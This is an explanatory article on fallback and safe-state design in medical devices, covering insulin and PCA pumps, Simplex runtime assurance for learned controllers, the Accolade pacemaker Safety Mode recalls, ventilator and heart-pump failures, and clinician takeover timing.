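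Continuing to calculate doses from the last reading can be worse than holding the last infusion rate. Felippe and colleagues warn against doing this with an old blood-pressure value during a long dropout. If the old reading is below the target, the integral term of a PID controller keeps growing, and the controller keeps raising the dose even if the patient's pressure has recovered.

Insulin systems avoid both problems by returning to the preset basal rate after a short wait. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) describes a planned trial of an MPC system that recalculated the basal rate every 10 minutes. If the system lost its sensor readings, the pump would return to its preset rate within 30 minutes. Blauw and colleagues recommend a shorter wait of 10 to 20 minutes.

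The pump in that trial also had protection that did not depend on the main algorithm, which ran on a phone. The pump received the sensor readings itself and could suspend insulin when glucose was low, even with the phone out of range. If the sensor failed, the pump lost this protection too, and the patient's safety depended on the preset rate.

All current closed-loop insulin systems fall back on a preset basal rate, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*. Basal insulin makes up about 30% to 50% of a person's daily total, so a badly set rate can do real harm. The traditional way to find the right rate is a series of fasting tests, each lasting 6 to 12 hours. Clinicians now more often estimate it from glucose readings and may then leave it unchanged for months, although a child's needs can change faster than that.

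The study examined about 45 days of records from each of 12 adults with insulin pumps. It excluded the periods around apparent meals, then calculated how much glucose rose or fell in each hour of a typical day. With a perfect basal rate, glucose would stay level. By that standard, the rate was wrong for 286 of the 288 hourly values. That figure exaggerates the problem, because any change from zero counted as an error and the method could not identify every meal correctly.

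Hourly changes in glucose ranged from a fall of 25.5 mg/dL to a rise of 46 mg/dL. If the fastest fall continued, someone starting at 110 mg/dL would drop below 70 mg/dL in just over an hour and a half.

A learned controller would need the same fallback as these pumps and algorithms, which are not learned controllers. It could also make a bad preset rate harder to notice, because the better the controller adapts to the patient, the less reason anyone has to check a rate that the pump uses only when the controller fails.

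### A pump that needs permission to run

A supervising computer can protect a patient on a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump by reading a patient monitor and stopping the pump if breathing weakens. In the design that mLab's *Physiological Control Systems* describes, the pump runs at its programmed rate unless the computer sends a stop signal. If the connection fails, the signal cannot arrive and the pump keeps running.

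*A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) describes a design that stops the pump when the connection fails. A clip on the patient's finger measures blood oxygen and sends the readings to the computer, which calculates how long the pump could run before the patient might be in danger. The computer then sends the pump a "ticket" to run for that long. The pump delivers the drug only while it holds a valid ticket, so if the connection stays down, the pump stops when the ticket expires.

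The length of a permission follows from a simple sum:

permission time = (extra dose the patient can tolerate ÷ maximum rate) − time needed to stop

Suppose the patient can tolerate another 1.0 mg and the pump delivers at most 0.1 mg per minute, including any doses the patient requests. The patient could reach that limit in 10 minutes. If stopping the pump takes up to one minute, the permission can last up to nine minutes.

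The tolerable dose must account for drug the patient has already received that has not yet acted. If the computer calculated 1.0 mg from the patient's current breathing alone, and 0.4 mg from earlier doses has yet to act, only 0.6 mg remains. The permission should then last six minutes minus the stopping time.

Shorter permissions limit an overdose more tightly but cause more needless stops. If the computer renews a nine-minute permission every minute, the pump can miss eight renewals in a row and keep running, but with a two-minute permission it can miss only one.

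The stopping time includes every delay between a change in the patient and the pump motor coming to rest. Lee and colleagues describe a safety check for a PCA system that divides patient states into an "alarming" region, which calls for action, and a "critical" region, which means imminent danger. The system is fast enough if

t_sensor + t_network + t_computer + t_pump < t_crit

Here t_crit is the shortest time in which a patient could pass from the alarming region to the critical one. The researchers found it using a patient model with a range of values for how the body handles the drug. But they assumed a linear relationship between drug concentration and vital signs, and did not define the exact boundaries of the two regions.

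Blood oxygen may also fall too late to give a useful warning. A sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide can detect failing breathing much sooner, but Lee and colleagues note that it is more expensive and more invasive.

Feng and colleagues argue that tickets should not add to the risk of overdose from an ordinary PCA pump. A ticket can stop the pump early but cannot raise its rate, so even a wrong ticket gives the patient no more drug than the pump would have given alone. If a new ticket never arrives, the pump runs only until the old one expires. This argument assumes that the pump reads its tickets correctly, which the manufacturer could verify formally.

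Feng and colleagues' argument is weaker on human behavior. A nurse who trusts the system may check the patient less often or set a more aggressive dose, and the pump could then do more harm than before. They rely on training and a dependable alarm to prevent this. Their proposal is preliminary, has no patient data, and covers only overdose, not the pain caused when the pump stops needlessly.

A permission that makes the device stop when it expires does not suit a ventilator. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* (Zhao and Yang, 2017) builds on a variant by Kim and colleagues in which the device receives a list of commands for the next few rounds. If no new list arrives, the device finishes the old one and then enters its fail-safe mode. For a ventilator, that mode could be steady breathing at fixed settings.

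The PCA designs here use fixed rules, but expiring permissions would work the same way with a learned controller, because the pump only has to check whether its permission is still valid. Expiry protects the patient if the controller stops communicating, but not if it wrongly classifies the patient as safe and keeps renewing the permission.

### The Simplex architecture

For patients whose treatment must keep adjusting after the main controller fails, a simpler controller can take over. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

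The architecture has three parts. The high-performance controller gives the best treatment, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, though it may treat the patient less well. A switch decides which of them is in charge. In each time step, the system works as follows:

1. The high-performance controller reads the patient's state and proposes a dose.
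2. The switch works out what state the patient could be in after that dose.
3. If the backup could still keep the patient within safe limits from there, the device gives the dose.
4. If not, the switch rejects the dose and puts the backup in charge.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the switching condition formally. Let s be the current state, a the proposed dose, and f(s, a) the state one time step later. Let β(s) be the dose the backup would give, and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states for which

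s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

In words, R contains no unsafe states, and a patient who starts in R stays there while the backup is in charge. The switch must act whenever

f(s, a) ∉ R

It may also act earlier, to leave a margin.

Phan and colleagues give the example of a small ground vehicle whose backup controller only brakes. At speed v, with maximum braking deceleration a_max, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2·a_max) to stop. The backup can prevent a collision only if it takes over while that distance is shorter than the gap to the nearest obstacle.

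Insulin already in the body keeps lowering glucose after the pump stops. In a simplified example, suppose the backup gives no insulin and its only task is to keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL. The patient is at 130, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, and one unit from earlier doses has yet to act. If the pump stops now, glucose will settle at 90. A proposed dose of 0.3 units would bring it to 78, so the switch allows it. A dose of 0.8 units would bring it to 58, so the switch rejects it and the backup takes over, even though the current reading looks healthy.

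Uncertainty about the patient makes the switch more restrictive. In this example, the largest acceptable dose is 0.5 units, but it falls to about 0.15 units if each unit might lower glucose by 52 instead of 40. The switch must allow only doses that are safe in every state the patient might reach, so a wide range of possible responses greatly limits what the high-performance controller can do.

A backup that only stops insulin cannot prevent high glucose. To keep the patient's glucose between the lower and upper limits, the backup must also give insulin, and its designers must verify those doses.

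A good switch does not hand control to the backup too soon. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested a switch on a simulated local power grid run by a neural network. The switch handed over control only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. In medicine, the last safe moment to switch comes earlier when a drug acts slowly.

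### What a Simplex guarantee depends on

The proof is only as reliable as its model of the patient. According to Lee and colleagues, such models contain values that differ greatly between people, change over time and are hard to measure. The switch also requires the patient's current state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have full access to this state and warn that reconstructing it from past data is prone to error. If a glucose sensor read 30 mg/dL too high, the switch would classify unsafe doses as safe.

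Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, because the system no longer behaves as its designers assumed. For example, if an insulin pump's cannula has slipped out, switching controllers does not help, since neither controller can get insulin into the patient.

The backup may be hard to verify in advance, particularly if it has to treat many different patients. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks made during use can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. A medical version would still need a reliable way to predict how each command will affect a patient.

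A simpler controller may treat patients better when the signal is poor. Felippe and colleagues compared two rule-based systems that gave vasopressors during obstetric anaesthesia, using readings from a finger cuff. The newer system also reacted to how quickly blood pressure was changing. Its median error was 13.1%, against 9.5% for the simpler version, and its pressure control was less steady. They think the extra rule reacted to noise in the readings.

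### Backups in pacemakers and learned controllers

A backup that runs on the same processor as the main controller can fail along with it. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) combined software with dedicated hardware so that the safety guarantee also covers faults in the operating system and microprocessor. They designed versions for a cardiac pacemaker and an inverted pendulum, a standard test in which a controller balances a rod.

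Bak and colleagues introduced faults only in the pendulum system, which kept working despite failures in its controller software and operating system. For the pacemaker, they compared the design's safety guarantees with those of an earlier pacemaker. Their study supports the general method but does not show how the pacemaker would behave during a fault.

The patent *System and method for providing bradycardia therapy by implantable device* (Stubbs, Doshi and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar backup. If a fault disables the implant's main control circuits, a separate hardware "safety core" continues basic pacing. The patent does not report results in patients, and recalls of some pacemakers have shown that backup pacing can itself do harm.

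Both pacing designs are fail-operational. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* uses the system-level version of Simplex to show that reduced function can be enough for safety. This kind of backup could also protect a patient if a learned controller crashes, because it does not depend on how that controller works. The device would also need a switch that checks each dose, in case the controller runs normally but chooses a bad one.

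Phan and colleagues applied Simplex to a neural network that controlled a simulated artificial pancreas. While the backup was in control, the network kept proposing doses, which the patient did not receive. The researchers trained the network on these proposals, penalising those that would have been unsafe.

A separate experiment on an inverted pendulum compared two ways of training a network. One replaced each unsafe action with the backup's safe action and trained the network on the replacement. The other trained the network on its own unsafe actions, with a penalty, but did not carry them out. When tested from 1,000 random starting positions, the networks trained on the backup's actions made an unsafe move in every run, while those trained with penalties made none. A learned controller whose errors were always corrected during training may therefore be unsafe without the correction.

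Some designs put a fixed limit on a learned component and have no second controller. *Explainable AI for gastrointestinal lesion surveillance and precision targeted drug delivery* simulated a system in which a learned image classifier guides the dose. When the classifier wrongly reported disease, the dose rose, but a fixed cap limited the drug concentration. When it missed disease, treatment came late, which the study did not count as a safety violation. The delay may be acceptable when treatment can wait, but a cap alone would not protect a patient who needs insulin or a vasopressor.

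### Making the switch

Changing the controller does not remove the drug already given. In the earlier example, the pump was giving 3 units an hour when it lost its sensor. An hour at that rate delivers 2 units more than a preset rate of 1 unit an hour. Because rapid-acting insulin takes about 90 minutes to peak, most of that surplus has yet to act when the preset rate begins. A safer fallback would start below the preset rate and rise to it as the surplus wears off. To do this, the pump needs its own record of recent doses, and that record must survive if the phone or processor running the algorithm fails.

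Changing the rate abruptly can also do harm, especially with drugs that act within minutes. Felippe and colleagues recommend limiting how fast a controller can change the dose. In computer simulations, Sriram and colleagues gave their blood-pressure controller a series of intermediate targets instead of one final target. The targets changed quickly at first and then more slowly, because lowering very high pressure too fast can cut the blood supply to organs.

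If the current dose is dangerous, the device should change it immediately rather than gradually. An opioid pump, for example, needs to stop at once when the patient's breathing is failing. The safety requirements for a reference PCA pump, which Lee and colleagues helped develop with FDA, specify two ways to stop the motor. After a fault, the pump must stop immediately, even in the middle of a stroke, but for other alarms it finishes the stroke first.

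When two devices depend on each other, the order in which they change state also matters. Surgeons sometimes use a laser near the airway of a patient on a ventilator, and the oxygen must be low before the laser fires, or the patient could catch fire. If a computer sends both commands at once and the ventilator's command is lost, the laser may fire while the oxygen is still high. Zhao and Yang therefore propose that the computer lower the oxygen first, wait for the ventilator to confirm, and only then allow the laser to fire. After the cut, the laser must be off before the ventilator raises the oxygen again.

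### When automatic control can resume

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently once it has taken over. This is the most cautious rule, but after a five-minute sensor dropout it would needlessly leave an insulin user without automatic control. Later versions, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable.

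A device that resumes too readily may switch back and forth. If an insulin pump suspends delivery at 80 mg/dL and restarts it at 81, ordinary sensor noise could stop and start it repeatedly. Restarting only at 100 would prevent most of this. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Felippe and colleagues also recommend a minimum time between changes of command. Both measures make a patient who needs insulin wait longer for it.

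Phan and colleagues set a stricter test for returning control than for taking it away. In their artificial pancreas, the system first simulated what would happen if the neural network were in charge for the next T time steps. Control returned only if none of the simulated doses would have triggered the switch:

f(s_k, a_k) ∈ R for every step k from t to t + T

Here t is the current step, and s_k and a_k are the simulated state and dose. For the ground vehicle, they used a simpler rule, returning control once the vehicle was far enough from the switching boundary. In both cases, the exact setting made little difference to the results.

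If the model is right, the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the switch can always hand control back to the backup. But in a patient, each return to automatic control can add drug that the backup cannot remove, and the simulation cannot include a meal the patient has not announced.

The main controller also needs preparation before it resumes. In a PID controller, the integral term can build up during a dropout or while the pump is at its limit, and then cause a large, unnecessary dose. Designers can prevent this by freezing or resetting the term. A learned controller that uses recent readings as input has a similar problem, because the gap in the data may be unlike anything in its training.

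How easily a device should resume depends on why it stopped. After a brief loss of communication, several good readings and an up-to-date record of the drug delivered may be enough. A new glucose sensor needs longer, since its readings can be unreliable for hours. If the main controller gave a bad dose while every component was working, a return to normal readings does not show that it would do better next time. Retraining it during use, as Phan and colleagues did, might help, but the device would then run a controller that its manufacturer had never tested.

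A fault in the device's own memory or processor is harder to recover from, because the part that checks whether the device has recovered may itself be faulty. For such faults, designers may choose a latched state, which the device cannot leave without outside service, reprogramming or replacement. This prevents a faulty controller from regaining control, but the patient remains on the fallback until someone can intervene.

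## What happens when the safe state harms the patient?

Designers choose a safe state before they know which patient will need it. In Boston Scientific's Accolade family of pacemakers, this state is called Safety Mode. It is meant to keep the heart beating after a serious fault, but in some patients it has caused the pauses that a pacemaker is meant to prevent. By 18 March 2026, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with a battery problem that can trigger Safety Mode, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The injury figure probably includes many operations to replace a pacemaker early.

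These pacemakers follow fixed rules and do not learn from data. Most of the case also applies to learned controllers, because a device that uses one would still need a trigger for its safe state, settings to use in that state, and a way to exit it.

### What Safety Mode does to pacing and sensing

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to the heart through one or more leads, which are insulated wires with electrodes near the end. It also uses the leads to sense the heart's own activity. It withholds the next pulse when it detects a natural beat and paces when no beat comes in time. If it registers another electrical signal as a heartbeat, it withholds a pulse the patient needs. Cardiologists call the false detection oversensing and the missing pulses pacing inhibition.

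The risk depends on where the pacemaker measures. Bipolar sensing compares two electrodes close together near the end of the lead, so it mostly picks up signals from the heart. Unipolar sensing compares the tip of the lead with the pacemaker's metal case, which usually sits under the skin near the collarbone, so it also picks up signals from the chest muscles. The sensitivity setting is the smallest voltage that counts as a beat, so a lower setting detects weaker signals, including more noise.

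In a letter to doctors, Boston Scientific (2024) listed the settings of Safety Mode, which nobody can reprogram:

| Feature | Setting in Safety Mode | Possible effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers paced | Right ventricle, or both ventricles in resynchronisation devices | Upper and lower chambers fall out of step |
| Rate | 72.5 beats per minute | No increase with exertion |
| Sensing | Unipolar, down to 0.25 mV | Muscle signals can stop pacing |
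| Pulse | Unipolar, 5.0 volts for 1.0 millisecond | Muscle twitching and faster battery drain |
| Response to a magnet | Disabled | Staff cannot use a magnet to force steady pacing |

Most of these choices are reasonable for a device that cannot identify what has broken. Unipolar pacing works even if the wire to the lead's second electrode has snapped, and a strong pulse is more likely to make the heart contract. The mode's defence against electrical noise should keep the device pacing regardless of what it senses, but pauses have still occurred.

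A missed pacemaker pulse may do little harm to a patient with a good heart rhythm of their own, but a pacemaker-dependent patient has no adequate rhythm to fall back on.

Boston Scientific knew of this danger before the Accolade recall. In 2021 it announced that batteries in its older Ingenio pacemakers could trigger Safety Mode. In 2023 it added that the mode could pause pacing for about 20 seconds and that three pacemaker-dependent patients had died, as Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues recount in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025). According to the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, the problem's occurrence rate rose from 8% when the devices were nine years old to 49% at eleven.

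### How a weak battery set it off

In the Accolade pacemakers, the fault began in the factory. Differences in how workers assembled the batteries left some with an unexpected concentration of lithium salts, which can leave too little electrolyte between the electrodes. The battery's impedance, its internal opposition to current, then rises. The voltage it can supply is roughly

V = E − I·R

Here E is the battery's voltage when nothing draws current from it, I is the current, and R is the impedance. In an illustrative example, a 2.8-volt battery with an impedance of 300 ohms loses 0.003 volts when the pacemaker draws 0.01 milliamps for ordinary pacing, and 1.5 volts when the pacemaker's radio draws 5 milliamps. A pacemaker can therefore pace normally for months on a bad battery and fail when it has to transmit.

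Doctors check pacemakers by telemetry, a radio link to a programmer in the clinic or a communicator in the patient's home. If the voltage drops too low during telemetry, the pacemaker resets itself and ends the transmission. Three resets within 48 hours put it into Safety Mode. In these devices, a battery that could still support normal pacing caused the resets, although repeated resets are a sensible sign of a failing computer. Safety Mode then drew more power from the battery.

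According to Boston Scientific, about 70% of the events happened during checks in a clinic, where staff could respond. The rest happened elsewhere, sometimes when the pacemaker automatically switched on its radio.

### Why the latched state meant surgery

Safety Mode is a latched state. According to FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, nobody can reverse it once a pacemaker enters it, and surgeons have to replace the device. If the patient is pacemaker-dependent, they should do so immediately.

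Surgery to remove the device can interrupt pacing, just as the mode itself can. Surgeons often cut and seal tissue with an electric current, which the sensitive unipolar circuit can register as heartbeats, causing the device to stop pacing. Pacing also stops when the surgeon lifts the case out of the body, because the case is one of the circuit's two electrodes. Boston Scientific told surgeons to expect both problems.

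A pacemaker that reaches the end of its battery normally keeps enough charge for another three months. One that enters Safety Mode because of high impedance may not last that long, so there may be little time to prepare. Its earlier estimates of remaining battery life no longer apply.

### The repairs and their side effects

The December 2024 recall covered about 13% of the Accolade family, all built before September 2018. No software fix was available yet. Boston Scientific advised doctors to replace a recalled pacemaker preventively if the patient was at risk of harm from Safety Mode and the battery had four years or less remaining. Other patients were to keep their devices and continue ordinary follow-up.

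New software arrived in August 2025. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) describes a daily test that switches on the radio for a few milliseconds and measures how the battery responds. The software then works in two stages:

1. If impedance is raised, the pacemaker issues an alert, Code-1003, at least three months before the old software would have entered Safety Mode.
2. If nobody replaces the device and impedance keeps rising, the software turns off wireless telemetry, so that the radio can no longer cause resets.

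Normal pacing and sensing continue throughout, but remote monitoring stops because it depends on the same radio. Boston Scientific stopped recommending preventive replacement for devices with the software installed.

The company also extended its advice to the whole Accolade family. By then it had counted 1,360 Safety Mode events caused by high impedance, of which 291 (21%) were in pacemakers outside the December recall. The risk per device was still much higher in the recalled group. For resynchronisation pacemakers, which coordinate the two ventricles in heart failure, the estimated rate over the device's lifetime was 3.27% in that group and 1.16% outside it.

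In August, Boston Scientific wrote that turning off telemetry eliminated the risk of Safety Mode outside the clinic. A month later, its second *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) withdrew that assurance and described two unintended behaviours. The software did not turn off the short automatic radio wake-ups that start a monitoring session, and these could still trigger Safety Mode as the battery got worse. A nearby magnet could also distort the daily test, causing a pacemaker with a good battery to lose its wireless telemetry. Some monitoring records then showed that the device had been due for removal since 1 January 2000.

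The next version, SMR6, followed in March 2026. It corrected both behaviours and a third problem that Boston Scientific had found internally, in which the battery status could get stuck. FDA knew of no patient whose device had shown this third problem. According to *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* in Cardiovascular Business, the new recall covered more than 1.4 million devices.

SMR6 left three problems. The first is that Code-1003 may be oversensitive, as FDA put it, and flag pacemakers that would never have entered Safety Mode outside the clinic. A doctor who acts on such an alert may operate to remove a working device, a more serious harm than the lost sleep and trust caused by an insulin pump's false alarms. FDA therefore points clinics to the company's technical staff for individual advice.

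The second harm is early replacement of the device. In August 2025, Boston Scientific expected normal battery life once the software prevented Safety Mode. Its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) gives a 7.6% chance that a resynchronisation pacemaker or an extended-life dual-chamber model will need early replacement because its telemetry has been turned off. Those devices lose an average of 10.9% of their expected life, which would be about 13 months for a ten-year battery.

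Safety Mode can still start in the clinic when wireless telemetry is off, because staff then communicate with the pacemaker through a wand held over the patient's chest, and this link can also trigger the mode. The warning applies to pacemaker-dependent patients without remote monitoring who have one of the same two device types with three years or less of battery life left. Boston Scientific is working on another software update, mainly to improve the battery test.

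Remote monitoring cannot give a direct warning once the radio is off. With SMR6, a monitored patient whose telemetry has stopped appears on a "Patient Not Monitored" page after 14 days, but the clinic gets no separate alert. Staff then have to find out why the data stopped, because an unplugged communicator could also be the cause.

### What the injury count includes

FDA does not break down the 2,557 serious injuries by type. Under its reporting rules, an injury can count as serious if it requires surgery to prevent permanent damage, so the total can include early replacements as well as faints and falls. Boston Scientific says early replacement is the most common clinical outcome of the battery problem.

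The totals support this reading. FDA's notice on the first recall listed 832 injuries and two deaths. The later figure of 2,557 is almost 1,200 more than the 1,360 Safety Mode events the company had counted by August 2025. New events may account for some of the gap, but removals after a Code-1003 alert, or before any fault appeared, probably account for much of it. FDA does not describe how the two additional patients died.

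Better evidence on direct harm comes from a study of US veterans' hospitals by Caughron, Dhruva and Raitt, which Boston Scientific cites in its letters. Among at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode, 52% had a major complication, ranging from near-fainting to death. If the same proportion held for the recalled resynchronisation pacemakers, an at-risk patient would have had about a 1.7% chance of such a complication over the device's lifetime (0.0327 × 0.52). This estimate is rough because the veterans' study also included Ingenio devices.

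Bahbah and colleagues compared Boston Scientific's Safety Mode with Abbott's and Medtronic's backup modes, using reports sent to FDA between 2014 and 2024. Of 648 major adverse events, 537 involved Safety Mode, 80 Abbott's mode and 31 Medtronic's. These counts do not measure how dangerous each mode is, because battery faults pushed many Boston Scientific pacemakers into Safety Mode and the reports do not record how many patients spent time in each mode.

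The descriptions of fainting are more informative. Reports mentioned oversensing or pacing inhibition in 204 of the 354 faints in Safety Mode, but in none of the 71 faints in the other two modes. More battery faults would not explain that difference, although publicity about Safety Mode may have led doctors to look for oversensing and report it. Bahbah and colleagues attribute most of the harm to Safety Mode's high sensitivity and conclude that the mode may be unsafe for pacemaker-dependent patients.

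### A safety switch that made sensing worse

The Accolade pacemakers have another protective response that relies on unipolar sensing. They regularly measure the impedance of each lead. A very high reading can mean a broken wire, so the pacemaker performs a "safety switch" from bipolar to unipolar pacing and sensing, which avoids the wire that may have failed.

*High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* (Christie, El Tobgy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the records of 514 patients who received an Accolade pacemaker at a Canadian hospital. The devices had 882 leads, 241 made by Boston Scientific and 641 by other manufacturers. Unexplained high impedance readings triggered a safety switch on 21 leads in 19 patients. All 21 leads were from other manufacturers (3.3% of the 641).

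Each switch followed a single high reading, with normal readings before and after. The likely cause was poor contact where the lead plugs into the pacemaker, perhaps because tiny particles had worn off the metal. The leads were probably intact, so the switch gave the patient no benefit and made the pacemaker more likely to pick up noise.

Two of the 19 patients fainted and five others nearly fainted. Recordings from two patients showed that noise had suppressed pacing for long periods, sometimes for more than a minute. Both had early surgery to replace the pacemaker. The recordings did not capture the two faints, so Christie and colleagues could not confirm that the switch had caused them.

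Unlike Safety Mode, this state could be reversed by reprogramming the device in the clinic. Staff at first restored bipolar pacing and sensing, but the switch happened again in five patients. They then combined unipolar pacing with bipolar sensing, which took the suspect electrode out of the impedance test but kept chest-muscle noise out of sensing. The researchers recorded no further switches.

A recoverable safe state helps only if someone notices that the device has entered it. The hospital did not routinely monitor pacemakers remotely at the time. The median switch came 12.4 months after implantation, but the median time until the clinic first documented a problem was 19.3 months. Because the high readings were isolated, requiring a second one before switching might have prevented many of these events, but it would also delay the response to a broken lead.

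### Ventilators and heart pumps that stop

A pacemaker in Safety Mode is meant to keep pacing, but some ventilators stop treatment when they enter their safe state. FDA's *Ventilator Correction*, from July 2026, concerns ResMed's Astral 100 and 150, which people use at home and in hospital. An electrical component can leak over time and damage the circuit board, which may put the ventilator into what FDA calls a "fail-safe state". The ventilator then sounds an alarm at full volume and can no longer deliver breaths.

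For a patient who cannot breathe unaided, that state is safe only if someone nearby has another ventilator or a resuscitation bag ready. ResMed had reported five serious injuries and no deaths by 23 June 2026. Replacement boards were scarce, so FDA told patients to keep using the ventilators unless their clinician advised otherwise, and to keep backup equipment nearby.

Philips designed a similar shutdown into its BiPAP V30, A30 and A40 ventilators. The ventilators could reboot for 5 to 10 seconds and then resume, sometimes with factory settings instead of the patient's. After three reboots in 24 hours, or occasionally without rebooting first, they stopped treatment and sounded an alarm. FDA's *Continuous Ventilator Correction* (2024) linked the problem to 10 injuries and seven deaths, and the trade magazine Sleep Review later reported 13 injuries and eight deaths. A forced restart may get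 the ventilator working again for a while. It takes about 60 seconds, according to Australia's regulator, the TGA.

A heart pump can also fail by restarting. Abiomed's Impella is a small pump on a catheter, run by a bedside controller, that helps a weak heart move blood. FDA's 2026 *Heart Pump Controller Correction* describes a software error that can occur when a patient has had almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes and the pressure in the left ventricle then suddenly changes. The controller's screen goes black, with no further alert, and the pump stops. The pump can take up to 75 seconds to resume by itself at its previous setting, and blood may leak backwards through the tube during that time.

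The patients who meet these conditions have hearts that pump almost no blood on their own. Abiomed had reported two serious injuries and one death by 27 April 2026. Replacing the controller does not help, because the new one has the same software and receives the same pressure signal. Clinicians can avoid the restart by running the pump at a low level, where the faulty calculation does not run, but Abiomed suggests this only for patients who also have another machine supporting their circulation.

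None of these notices describes a learned controller, but the same faults could stop one.

### When a device should be able to recover

A latched state keeps a faulty processor from regaining control, but in the Accolade pacemakers the battery caused the resets, and the circuits for normal pacing could still work. If doctors had been able to restore the normal settings for even a few weeks, they could have planned the replacement with less danger to the patient. But reprogramming requires telemetry, which triggered the resets. Leaving the safe state would have required a telemetry link that a worn battery could support.

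The later software uses a narrower safe state. It turns off the radio, because the radio overloads the battery, and leaves pacing unchanged. Patients lose remote monitoring, and some need a new pacemaker early, but they keep the settings their doctors chose. Designers can narrow the safe state this way only when they know which function is causing the problem. A direct test of the battery can identify that function, but a count of three resets does not.

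Automatic recovery has its own risks. A controller that restarts without removing the cause may stop again, as the Impella can, and a ventilator that resumes with factory settings may give the wrong treatment. A device needs to store the patient's settings where a crash cannot erase them. It also needs a limit on repeated restarts and, when it reaches that limit, a better fallback than stopping completely, such as ventilation at fixed settings.

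### Designing and testing for the most dependent patient

A safe state can work well on average and still fail the patients who rely on it most. Most people might tolerate a 20-second pause in pacing, but those who most need a backup cannot. Doctors could address this by choosing the backup settings at implantation. Patients with a sound bipolar lead could keep bipolar sensing. Those with no rhythm of their own could get pacing that ignores sensed signals, with a small risk that a pulse lands at the wrong moment in a natural beat and sets off a dangerous rhythm.

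Doctors cannot easily predict which patients Safety Mode will harm. Boston Scientific warns that asking patients to tense their muscles in the clinic does not reliably identify those whose pacing will stop. Safety Mode therefore has to tolerate electrical noise from muscles in any patient, and tests of it should include people who are moving about.

Short tests on new equipment would miss most of these failures. The Accolade battery problem appears in the last four years of a pacemaker's life, the ResMed component leaks with age, and the Impella error occurs only after more than 80 minutes without a pulse. Christie and colleagues found their problem only with leads from other manufacturers, although all the parts met international standards. Testing a safe state as thoroughly as normal operation means using worn batteries and mixed components, keeping the device in the state for as long as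 a patient might depend on it, and rehearsing how to end it, including by surgery.

The repairs need the same treatment. Boston Scientific reported faults in its first Accolade update within about a month of its release, and one of them involved an ordinary magnet.

This testing would be more important for a device with a learned controller, because a runtime monitor can move the device to its safe state whenever the algorithm proposes a doubtful dose, even if no component has failed. Such devices might enter their safe state far more often than Accolade pacemakers entered Safety Mode, so a flaw in that state that rarely affected pacemaker patients could regularly affect treatment.

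## Can the clinician take over in time?

Many fallback modes work only if a person soon takes control from the device, a step called a takeover. A home ventilator that stops and sounds an alarm needs someone nearby with a resuscitation bag, and an insulin pump on its preset rate needs someone to replace the failed sensor. The person has to complete the takeover within the limited time the fallback mode allows.

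### Where the time goes

The person has to notice the alarm, learn why automatic control ended, work out what the device has already delivered, choose a treatment and enter it. The treatment then needs time to act. A takeover is fast enough if

t_notice + t_cause + t_history + t_choice + t_entry + t_effect < t_safe

Here t_safe is how long the fallback mode keeps the patient out of danger.

Suppose a device that controls norepinephrine loses its blood-pressure signal. The times below are illustrative, apart from norepinephrine's delay of three to five minutes.

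| Step | Time taken | Time since automatic control ended |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and reach the bed | 60 seconds | 1 minute |
| Learn why control ended | 20 seconds | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Check how much drug the patient has received | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Choose a new rate | 30 seconds | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Enter it | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Wait for the drug to act | 3–5 minutes | 6–8 minutes |

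A nurse who is busy with another patient for the first four minutes needs 10 to 12 minutes in total, even if every later step is quick. If the pump stopped when the signal failed, a patient who depends on the drug could be in danger before the new rate takes effect. The same takeover might be early enough if the pump continued at a fixed rate.

An alarm is harder to notice at night, when the wearer may be asleep. In the main trial of the MiniMed 780G insulin pump, about 25% of exits from automatic control happened overnight (*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*).

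Even experts who are watching the patient can respond later than a machine. In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) asked 20 anaesthesiology residents and faculty to treat a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later, the clinicians repeated the case while a closed-loop system secretly managed the fluids and the simulator ignored their fluid commands. The closed-loop system began treatment significantly earlier than the clinicians had. The experiment compared responses to bleeding and did not test a takeover after a device failure.

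The device can shorten the next two steps by displaying the right information. FDA recommends that it show why the mode changed, how much drug it delivered automatically, the recent history of vital signs and how to fix the problem.

A clinician who takes over quickly without the dose history can cause an overdose. Suppose an insulin user's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. A carer who looks only at the current reading would give 3.25 units. If the pump has already given two units that have not yet acted, the right dose is 1.25 units, and giving 3.25 would bring glucose down to 40. The same problem can arise when automatic control resumes without a record of manual treatment, so FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for any treatment given in the meantime.

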